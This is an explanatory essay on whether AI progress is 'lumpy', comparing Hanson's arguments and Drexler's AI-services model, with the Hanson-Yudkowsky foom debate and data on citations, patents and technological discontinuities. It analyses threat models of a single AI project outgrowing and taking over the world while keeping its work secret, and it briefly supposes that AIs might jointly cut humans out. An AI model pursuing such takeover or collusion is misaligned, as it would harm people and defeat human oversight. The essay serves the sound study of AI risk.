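# Lumpiness of AI progress: Robin Hanson's forecasts and Eric Drexler's AI services compared

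## What does it mean for AI progress to be lumpy?

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), lumpiness is the degree to which a total comes from a few large pieces instead of many small ones. The total can be all the progress in a research field, where the pieces are separate discoveries, or all the work that AI systems do, where the pieces are the systems. People argue about lumpiness because of the fear that one small team will discover something that lets its AI improve too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

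Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued against that scenario since the late 1990s, on the ground that AI improves through many small innovations, far more than one team can make alone. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer whose earlier work was on nanotechnology, published a different case against it. He argued that advanced AI can be a large collection of services, each with a limited job, so nobody needs to build a single all-purpose machine mind. Hanson saw a resemblance to his own argument. The two arguments are similar, but they concern different lumps and are easy to confuse.

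### Two kinds of lump

Rain is a good example of lumpiness. Pendergrass and Knutti, in *The Uneven Nature of Daily Precipitation and Its Change*, found that at the median weather station, half of the year's precipitation falls on the 12 wettest days. Snider (2018), in *Half of the world's annual precipitation falls in just 12 days*, reports that a quarter falls in six days and three-quarters in 27. If the same amount of rain fell every day, half the year's supply would take about 182 days. A farmer who fails to collect water on the 12 wettest days loses half the year's supply, but would lose very little by missing 12 drizzly days.

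Money can be lumpy in the same way. A charity pays wages and rent evenly through the year, but its government grants and large donations arrive in bursts. *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on Hanson's use of the word, gives this example and raises the question of how uneven a distribution has to be before it counts as lumpy. There is no agreed cut-off, but Hanson's claim does not really need one because it is about shares of the total. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he accepted that a few innovations are much bigger than the rest but denied that those few account for most of the total.

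In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler, Hanson (2019) distinguishes innovation lumps from task lumps. An innovation lump is a single advance that supplies a large share of all progress in a field. A task lump is a wide set of tasks that is much cheaper to do in one system than in several.

Suppose a law firm wants software to translate contracts, check them for errors and negotiate changes. These tasks form a lump if one program has a real advantage over three separate ones. This could happen if negotiating requires nearly all the information produced by translating and checking, and transferring it between programs is slow and loses detail. If three programs do the work about as well and as cheaply as one, the tasks don't form a lump, and three suppliers can share the business.

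Neither kind of lump implies the other. A single breakthrough in training methods might improve hundreds of narrow products from hundreds of firms, which would be a large innovation lump without a task lump. An airliner combines thousands of small engineering improvements from many companies, but it only works as a whole. An AI system could also be a task lump without a large innovation lump, if it came from many small improvements but couldn't sensibly be split up.

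Hanson did suggest one connection in the AI Impacts interview. He thinks of an intelligent system as a toolkit in which most of the value lies in many specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small, because even a large percentage gain on a small tool adds little to the whole. This inference does not extend to task lumps, because a system made of thousands of small tools can still be cheapest to run as a single system.

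### From a mailing list to AI services

The argument began on an internet mailing list in September 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, had described the field's history as a few big wins among many failures. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that if half a dozen insights made up most of AI progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who read and understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was far from true. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, answered the same day that the essential insight of general relativity can be stated in two sentences that still take years to understand.

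That is a fair objection to the one-page test, because a short statement can carry a very large idea. But it doesn't settle what takes up the years of study. Yudkowsky himself described the big insight as part of a science made up mostly, at least by number, of small ones.

Ten years later both men were writing for the blog Overcoming Bias, and in late 2008 they debated the local explosion, which they called "foom," in dozens of posts. In a local explosion, one initially small project or system quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. A project here is the team, firm or state effort that builds an AI, not the AI system itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts.

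Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to spend millions on a set of tools that help to improve one another. It would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The improvement has to be "local" to UberTool, because if every other toolmaker sped up along with it, the world would change very quickly but UberTool would not dominate any industry.

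The next landmark was the 2014 book *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom asked whether a single project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) explains that the answer depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the others. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the lead was a few months to a few years. A lead of that size may mean little when progress is slow, but it could be enough if AI goes from modest to overwhelming within months.

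Grace added that the copies of one AI program could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners might control different copies and use them for different ends. This is what usually happens with a successful technology. Whether a dominant system makes one project dominant therefore depends on who controls the copies and whether the copies act together.

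In January 2019 Bostrom's institute published Drexler's book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that pursues its own goals across many domains. Drexler preferred to talk about AI services. An AI service is an AI system, or a combination of systems, described by the bounded task it performs for a user. In the standard example, a translation system might draw on a deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task would still end when the translated text was complete. In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence is a growing set of such services, including the service of developing new ones.

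"Service" here describes what a system does and implies little about how it works inside. Drexler's model allows for agents as products that carry out particular tasks, but it doesn't rely on an agent with open-ended aims to drive all further progress.

In a comment published on 14 February 2019, Hanson called Drexler's report "a somewhat similar anti-lumpiness argument", but about tasks. He noted that Drexler expected small task lumps, while Drexler's critics expected large ones.

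### How soon, how fast, how concentrated

Arguments about AI takeoff often conflate three questions: how soon AI will be able to do most of what people do, how fast things will change around that time, and how much of the resulting power will end up with one project. Someone can give an extreme answer to one and a mild answer to another.

In a 2019 interview, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several centuries. Progress since then makes that forecast look much too slow. But one can reject his timeline and keep the rest of his argument, because even if AI arrives early, there may still be many AI projects of similar strength.

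Lumpiness has some bearing on the date, or at least on how much warning people get. Hanson's example in the interview was an AI that arrives all at once, after an average wait of two centuries. If the breakthrough is equally likely in any year, the chance that it comes next year is half a percent, which is high enough to justify preparing now. Many small steps make the date more predictable. In a simple model with one all-or-nothing breakthrough, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about as long as the average wait, so 200 years. If the breakthrough is replaced by 100 successive, independent steps that take two years each on average, the average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation falls to about 20, because the relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. This only helps people who know roughly how many steps remain. Hanson conceded that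 without such knowledge the arrival could still seem close to random.

Lumpiness is also separate from speed, since small steps can come very quickly. In 1998 John Clark, another member of the mailing list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson (1998), in a second message headed *Re: Singularity*, did not rule this out, but said he would have to hear why the rate should rise that much. Drexler expects something like this, with AI taking over the tasks of AI research one after another and each one speeding up the rest. He describes this fast improvement as happening across distributed systems, with no single self-improving machine at the centre.

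Fast progress also differs from a sudden jump. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates a switch to a new mode of growth from a single mode that is very steep. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier pace would have produced the same gain, so an advance worth ten years of ordinary progress is a ten-year discontinuity. One large innovation can cause such a jump. The *Lumpiness* entry raises the possibility that a small one might too, if it is the last missing part of something that did not work before, which means that small insights do not guarantee smooth results.

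Lumpiness matters most for concentration. In November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry pulls away from the others. One was "lumpy design", the idea that quality varies more between competitors the more it depends on a few crucial choices.

Suppose two teams have equal resources and no access to each other's work. If there are 100 small advances, each worth one point, and each team has an even chance of finding each one, both teams will average 50 points, and a given team will score between 40 and 60 about 96 times in 100. If there is instead a single advance worth 100 points, again with an even chance for each team, the average is still 50, but half the time one team will have 100 points and the other will have none.

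The example leaves out most of the real competition, including differences in money and staff, and it assumes that neither team can learn from the other. Several of Hanson's other factors concern this kind of learning, which he called "info leaks". Leakage, more broadly, is the spread of one project's advances to others through sale, publication, copying, staff moves or theft. If the losing team can copy the winner's 100-point advance within a month, the advance gives the winner a lead for at most a month. So a project that hopes to dominate through one big discovery must also keep it from leaking long enough to use it, while a project that relies on small discoveries has to make them faster than everyone else put together.

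## Why did Hanson think no single project could outgrow the world?

Hanson started with toolmaking. A better lathe cuts better drill bits, which help to build the next lathe. In the first of the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson wrote that a set of tools can improve very quickly when such feedback loops are short and strong. But he thought these bursts of improvement usually end soon. He counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. His imaginary company, UberTool, planned to start another burst of that size in private.

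### Engelbart's laboratory

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, then spent years leading a skilled group to carry out that plan. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools were enough to outgrow the world, Engelbart's team should have got at least part of the way. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

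Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ideas. Those insights usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. For example, someone who has watched a demonstration of a word processor still has to work out how far back "undo" should go, what happens when two people edit the same sentence, and why a footnote prints on the wrong page.

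This is only one case, and Engelbart never set out to take over the world. Yudkowsky's objection was that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better computer tools made his engineers only slightly faster at making still better tools. He compared this to buying bonds whose interest is so low that it buys hardly any more bonds. If he was right, Engelbart's failure is evidence about weak loops, but a machine that redesigns its own mind might have a strong one.

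### How far the winner pulls ahead

"Lumpy design" was one of fifteen factors Hanson listed as deciding a winner's lead, and some of the others matter just as much to his argument.

Leaks shrink a project's lead, and they are more useful to rivals that share its standards. If two companies write software in the same language for the same chips, either can quickly adopt a trick it learns from the other, but the trick may be worthless to a company whose machines work in a completely different way. The gap also narrows because companies depend on one another. A phone maker that doubles its sales needs twice as many screens, so the screen maker grows too, and it can sell its improved screens to the phone maker's rivals.

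Some factors widen the gap. Past wins may give a competitor more resources for the next round, which Hanson called cumulative advantage. If something valuable is easy to seize and defend, whoever takes it first can use it to get further ahead.

Hanson thought the list explained why some past outcomes were very unequal. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. He thought the main reason for the difference was that information leaked much more easily by the time people farmed and built factories. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

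Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily knowledge would leak from one AI system to another. Yudkowsky expected the systems' designs to differ so much that they would have trouble sharing what they had learned. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would store the idea in what amounts to two different languages, and each might find it easier to learn about apples from scratch than to import the other's knowledge. Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts with a great variety of designs and then settles on a standard one, which is how steam-powered cars disappeared. Once AI had its standards, he expected groups that shared improvements to beat those that worked alone.

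### A project with 1% of the world's research

A project's share of AI progress varies more when that progress comes from fewer innovations. Suppose a project does 1% of the world's AI research. All progress comes from n equally important innovations, and the project has a 1% chance of winning each one. On average it will make 1% of all progress, whatever n is. But the standard deviation of its share, which measures how far the result typically strays from the average, is √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). That is about 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 innovations and 7 points with two.

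With two innovations, the project has about a 2% chance of winning at least one and so making at least half of all progress. With ten, it would have to win at least five, and the chance of that is about 1 in 40 million. The project's average share of progress is the same in both cases, but its share varies more when progress comes from fewer, larger innovations.

People who fear a local explosion don't much care which project pulls ahead, though. If a hundred projects of this size do all the world's research, the chance that any of them makes half the progress is much higher than the chance that a particular one does.

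| Number of equal innovations | Standard deviation of one project's share | Chance that a given project makes at least half of all progress | Chance that any of the 100 projects does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 2% | 100% |
| 4 | 5 points | 0.06% | 6% |
| 10 | 3 points | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | practically zero | practically zero |

Ten innovations, rather than thousands, would be enough for this part of Hanson's argument, as long as the projects are small. But a larger project, with 20% of the world's research, would have about a 3% chance of winning at least five of the ten.

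The calculation leaves out leaks, which help the losing projects. It also assumes that winning one innovation does not improve a project's chance of winning the next, which Yudkowsky thought was badly wrong for AI.

### Intelligence as thousands of modules

In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson wrote that he still couldn't see how a local explosion would happen. He uses "intelligence" to mean being good at many different mental tasks. Human brains do these tasks with many specialised parts, or modules, refined by evolution, and computers do them with software libraries that programmers have slowly built up. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so improving one part wouldn't make it much more intelligent.

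Hanson also thought that to become much better at inventing things in general, a project would need much better versions of a great many modules. He thought this was far more work than a project the size of the ones that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could do. The rest of the world would also be innovating as fast as it could, and he doubted that one small project could outpace everyone else put together. Secrecy would stop others from building on the project's work, but it would also stop the project from selling its inventions to pay for more research.

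Hanson asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who knows only that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it in the city square, commanding everyone to bow down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places, and Hanson thought superintelligence would be the same. The analogy assumes that intelligence resembles industry in this way. Someone in 1900 might have found it just as silly that a single bomb could destroy a city, though one later did.

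Hanson made an exception for brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular human brain. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the last improvement could bring a sudden gain.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced a passage in which Hanson broke the local explosion into stages:

1. A small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI, meaning its overall design.
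2. The improved AI helps the team to find several related innovations quickly.
3. Together these make the AI better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, at stealing, or at some mixture of the two.
4. The AI uses this advantage to gather resources until it is more powerful than everyone else, all within days to months.

The third stage is the hardest to believe, because "the rest of the world" includes every other AI and everyone trying to prevent theft. In 2017 Hanson described another way the process might begin. A system might grow past some natural threshold above which systems have abilities far out of proportion to their size. A team would have to reach that threshold well before anyone else, but it would not need a brilliant discovery to do so.

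After describing the stages, Hanson listed fifteen objections in a single paragraph. He argued, for example, that architecture had made only a modest difference to system performance in sixty years of AI research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the studies Hanson cited were much less conclusive than his flat assertions. Muehlhauser, who considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea of a local explosion, agreed.

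Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, added that progress in a narrow technology is often jumpy, but the jumps average out over a wider field. Suppose AI consists of 100 equally important tasks, and each has a one-in-ten chance of doubling in quality in any given year and otherwise stays the same. A single task will typically go years without improving and then suddenly double, but the total quality of all 100 will grow by about 10% in the first year, give or take 3 percentage points.

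This averaging only works if the leaps are independent. A breakthrough that improved all 100 tasks at once would not average out, and believers in a local explosion have that kind in mind. Hanson answered that "mental tasks" is an even broader category than energy or transport, so the breakthrough would have to be bigger than one that transformed either of those. He thought this would be very unusual in the history of innovation.

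### Fast growth without a winner

Hanson expected AI to bring very fast growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response to one of his later posts, quotes his forecast that after a transition of about a decade, the world economy may double every few months. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, which is growth of less than 5% a year.

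Hanson based this forecast on the three earlier jumps in growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In 2013 he wrote that each jump had spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that all three seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He called these three cases a "useful, if weak" guide.

Hanson could imagine the whole AI industry growing very quickly, but found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. He pictured a large community of developers who follow common standards and share much of the knowledge in their AIs. If a project has 1% of the world's AI capacity, and both it and the world grow sixteenfold, it still has 1%. To match everyone else combined, it needs between six and seven more doublings than they get.

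Yudkowsky pointed out that even if AIs kept pace with one another, they might all leave humans behind and then agree to cut them out. Hanson replied that the AIs would depend on laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by robbing people. Even if he was wrong about that, there could still be many AIs of similar strength.

### Yudkowsky's replies

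In November 2008, Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was more than 10%.

Yudkowsky cited the human brain as a precedent. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's and very similar in design, but four chimpanzees together are not as capable as one human. Evolution produced this difference by blind trial and error, and the result was a species that builds cities and computers. If such a modest change in a brain could have that effect, a change in an AI's design might have a similar one. He also saw no reason to think human brains are close to the limit of what is possible, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and people make mistakes even on very simple problems.

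Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. In a summary a few days later, Hanson argued that humans beat other primates mainly by passing on what they learned. Culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it to build on, so a small difference in brains could matter enormously once humans crossed that threshold and chimpanzees couldn't copy them.

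This explains how humans won without any great leap in brain design, but a small difference still let one species take over, and an AI might cross some other threshold. The better reply is that chimpanzees couldn't borrow human language or genes, whereas an AI company can read its rivals' papers and hire their staff.

Yudkowsky's other main argument was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI gets better at making itself better. People have improved their tools, farms and scientific methods, and writing and science have helped them use their brains better, but the basic design of those brains has stayed roughly the same. An AI that understood its own design could improve that design, and each gain would help it make the next.

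He illustrated this with a simple model of a civilisation of people who live as software on the computers they make. Let y be computing power and t be time. With ordinary human researchers, computing power grows exponentially, so y = e^t. If the researchers speed up along with their computers, he suggested, the power they already have should take the place of time in setting the rate of progress:

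dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, and it goes to infinity as t approaches C. Yudkowsky didn't expect y to actually become infinite. He thought the curve would apply for as long as computing power would otherwise have kept growing exponentially. But the model contains only one civilisation, so it supports very fast growth but has no bearing on whether one project would outgrow the others.

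In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the argument into a question about returns on investment. He asked whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains enough extra intelligence to keep improving. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to an average of k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1.

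In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The physicists had time to shut it down because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If each fission had caused that many further fissions without the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on how large the returns are and how soon they arrive.

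An AI that needs a new chip factory has to wait years for its returns, but one that can rewrite its own software may get them within hours. Yudkowsky pointed out that an investment that returns 0.1% in an hour is much better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, if the investor can keep reinvesting. At 0.1% an hour, the money grows more than 6,000-fold in a year.

Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came mostly from human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Evolution also did this without reinvesting its gains, since smarter apes did not make natural selection any more effective. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was very oversimplified, and that what is hard for evolution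 may not be hard for engineers.

He also took the problem of leaks seriously. Knowledge crosses borders, so the country with the most knowledge does not keep pulling further ahead of the rest. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others already knew. But Yudkowsky thought that with high enough returns, there would be no time to catch up this way. If the leading AI improved enough in a week, a rival only seven days behind would be too late.

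In 2008 Yudkowsky said that an intelligence explosion lasting two years would serve his argument just as well as one lasting a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

### Feedback outside the project

Hanson accepted that there would be feedback, because better software makes it easier to write more software. But he argued that this would also help anyone outside the project who could buy or copy the software. If the effect is nearly as strong outside the project as inside, the project's share of the total hardly changes. In 2011 he made a similar point about computers' advantages over brains, such as speed and self-modifying code. Every AI team has those advantages, so they can't explain why one team would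 beat the rest.

Hanson thought a single project could outgrow the world only if it had a series of powerful insights into architecture that its rivals lacked, and he believed such insights were rare. He expected most of an AI's ability to come from what he called content, the many small, separate pieces of knowledge and skill that a system accumulates.

Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to quantify this in December 2008. Hanson imagined an AI system finding twenty deep insights, each doubling its effectiveness and making it just able to find the next. Together they would multiply its power by about a million. He thought this was far too little to take over the world, and three days later he guessed that a takeover would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Yudkowsky thought that was far too high for the early stages. He expected an AI to need two to six orders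 of magnitude of growth to get from sustaining its own improvement to being able to build advanced nanotechnology.

Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so if Yudkowsky's estimate was right, Hanson's twenty insights would have been just about enough. But neither could show that twenty such insights existed, and one team would still have had to find them all before the first few leaked.

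Hanson also distrusted equations that go to infinity. Anyone can get explosive growth on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything else, including diminishing returns. Real economies contain many such feedback loops, and they usually settle into steady exponential growth. In 2013 he added that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the past few million years, but growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. AI that can redesign itself would be one more factor, and most factors don't cause that kind of speedup.

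That is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary new factor, but Yudkowsky argues that this one is not ordinary. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a related complaint about forecasting from past growth. Someone who wants to know whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity should study the bomb, not the history of economic growth. The essay also argues that a superintelligent AI could create its own highly productive economy from scratch, whatever the human economy was like. A commenter objected that an AI would be that intelligent only after it had outgrown all the others, so its intelligence can't explain how it got ahead or why its owners failed to control its early growth.

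By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view on sharing. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to publish their code and adopt one another's improvements. This example and Hanson's argument about standards persuaded him that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable". He still leaned towards a single winner, mostly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh the other factors.

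## Does most of the value of innovation come from small steps?

Hanson's case against a local explosion depends on the general claim that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. In March 2018 he proposed a way to check whether machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, is an exception. Yudkowsky had recently offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one very large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's view of how earthquakes vary in size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

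Hanson suggested looking at citations instead. If bigger advances attract more citations, and machine learning has unusually big advances, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. He expected citations to be about as concentrated in recent machine learning as in any other field.

### One curve for many sciences

The finding he relied on goes back to Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*. They counted citations to articles in 14 fields and found that the counts varied widely by field. An article with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. When they divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for the different fields were nearly the same. By this measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5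 times the average) ranks above a developmental biology paper with 100 (2.6 times the average).

The shared curve is close to a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the citation counts follow a bell curve. The variance of those logarithms, s², determines how unequal the citations are. Radicchi and his colleagues found an s² of 1.3 for all fields together, and between 1.0 and 1.8 for individual fields.

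The share of citations that go to the most-cited papers can be calculated from s². The top fraction q of papers receives a share of Φ(s − z), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x, and z is the point with a fraction q of the area to its right. For the top 1% of papers, z is 2.33. If s² is 1.3, s is 1.14, and the share is Φ(−1.19), or about 12%.

| Papers | Share of citations if s² = 1.0 | If s² = 1.3 | If s² = 1.8 |
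|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Top 1% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Top 10% | 39% | 44% | 52% |
| Bottom 50% | 16% | 13% | 9% |

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that the few most cited papers have a "relatively small fraction" of all citations. That is true of the top 1%, but the top 13% have half of all citations, and the bottom half of the field has only 13%. So although most papers get few citations, together they don't account for most of the total.

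Still, a local explosion would need much bigger lumps than these. Radicchi and his colleagues counted citations to 7,399 astronomy articles from 1999, and the most cited article had 1,028, only 0.6% of the total. The largest share for any single paper in their data was under 5%, in a set of 444 neuroimaging papers. On the lognormal curve, half of the astronomy citations would go to about 940 papers, far more than one team could write in a year.

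Inequality of this kind also makes little difference to the earlier example of a project with 1% of the world's research. With 10,000 equal innovations, the standard deviation of the project's share was 0.1 percentage points. It rises to about 0.2 if the innovations vary in size as citations do. Hanson's description of innovation as mostly small steps is too simple, but his conclusion about small projects still holds if citations are a fair measure of size.

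### Is machine learning different?

The curve isn't quite as universal as Hanson thought. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested it on 184 fields. They scored each paper relative to its field's average, pooled all the papers, and picked out the top 10%. If every field had the same curve, about 10% of each field's papers would be in this group, and chance would put only about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%. In fact, 55 fields were outside that range. Crystallography had only 7% of its papers in the top group, while the materials science of paper and wood had 14%.

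Much of this variation came from papers that nobody had cited, which Radicchi and his colleagues had left out. Without them, 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The fields that stood out in 1999 had tended to stand out in 1994 too, so the differences were not just noise. Waltman and colleagues suggested that some fields may really have a few very influential papers and many minor ones. They also found that fields differed more when they counted only the first three years of citations, which makes it harder to test a field as new as modern machine learning.

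Nobody seems to have run Hanson's test as he described it, by comparing machine learning papers with papers of the same age in other fields. The closest attempt is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which measured citation inequality among 7.2 million computer science papers. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper has nearly all of them. The coefficient rose from 0.60 in 2017 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly. If citations still followed a lognormal curve, the rise to 0.69 would increase the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers from about 13% to 19%.

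This is some evidence against Hanson's expectation. But Lu and colleagues counted the citations that papers of every age received in each calendar year, so part of the rise may come from citations to old classics. They also looked at computer science as a whole and did not compare its citation inequality with that of other fields.

Citations in computer science were already very unequal before the recent boom in machine learning. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) found that the top 7% of journal articles had more than half of the citations, while the curve with an s² of 1.3 would give them 37%. Citations of conference papers were even more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.88. Some of this inequality comes from combining subfields with very different citation habits, and citations were less unequal within individual journals and conferences. In ten computing conferences examined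 in *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025), the bottom half of papers had between 9% and 17% of citations, close to the 13% on the curve.

In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Citations were generally spread most unequally across papers in machine learning and least unequally in research on the web and information retrieval. They guessed that web and information retrieval research progresses mainly by refining established methods, which is how Hanson would expect AI in general to progress. In most of the subfields, citations were most unequal for papers from 2015 to 2019, though later papers have had less time to collect citations.

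*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) looked at papers by scientists in other fields who use AI in their work. In every field it examined, citations were more unequal among these papers than among other papers. The top 20% of these papers had about 80% of the citations, compared with 62% on the lognormal curve. That may reflect which uses of AI became fashionable more than the size of advances in AI itself.

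### What citations can miss

A few days after proposing the test, Hanson pointed out that even a perfect version would have a problem, because citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose the best discovery in one field is a hundred times as important as the second best, while the best discovery in another is only slightly better than the second best. If researchers in both fields give the best discovery 1,000 citations and the second best 500, the two fields will have the same citation curve even though one is much lumpier. Hanson thought this would be surprising, and wanted clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness before he believed it. But in the 2019 interview he allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't show.

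A paper with many citations also tends to attract more, because researchers often find papers through the reference lists of other papers. Two equally useful papers can end up with very different citation counts because one happened to be cited more early on. This would make citations more unequal than the advances behind them. It might also explain why such different fields have similar curves, since researchers everywhere find papers in much the same way.

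Other errors could hide large lumps. A company may keep a very valuable discovery secret, so the discovery gets no citations. A method can also become so familiar that people use it without citing anyone.

### Patents and profits

Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. In 1986, the economist Ariel Pakes estimated the value of European patents from how long their owners kept paying to renew them. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* gives his results. The top 10% of patents held 47% of the total value in Germany, 56% in Britain and 69% in France. The bottom half held 7%, 3% and 2%.

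German patents were therefore about as top-heavy as citations, and French ones much more so. Other data on the rewards of innovation are more extreme. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), Scherer and Harhoff found that the top 10% of each sample captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. The data included profits from 98 new drugs that reached the American market in the 1970s, according to a related article by Scherer.

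Scherer and Harhoff concluded that the rewards are so unequal that even an investor with many projects can't average away the risk. This is awkward for Hanson's argument that jumps in narrow technologies average out over a wider field. Averaging works well if the jumps are of similar size, but badly if one success can outweigh hundreds of others.

But these figures measure how much an invention earned its owner, which can be very different from how much it advanced a field. A minor change to a best-selling drug may earn a fortune, and inventors who give away a major discovery earn nothing from it. The figures also don't settle Hanson's question of whether patents are more unequal in value in AI than in other fields.

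### Looking for sudden jumps

Citations and patents show how the value of innovation is divided among innovations, but not whether it arrives suddenly. Hanson's example of smooth progress was the record of the best locomotive available at each point since about 1800. He recalled that the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tested this on a larger set of technologies. The researchers looked for cases in which a technology might have jumped ahead, found historical data on 38 trends, and compared each new record with the value expected from the earlier trend. For example, suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. It should reach 610 in five years, but if a new invention takes it to 800 by then, it has made 100 years of progress in five years,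 which is a jump of 95 years.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years across 20 of the trends. But many of these were in patchy or noisy data, where the earlier trend was hard to determine. Only ten events clearly caused a jump of more than a century.

| Event | What jumped | Size of the jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
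| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
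| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of the longest span | Over 100 |

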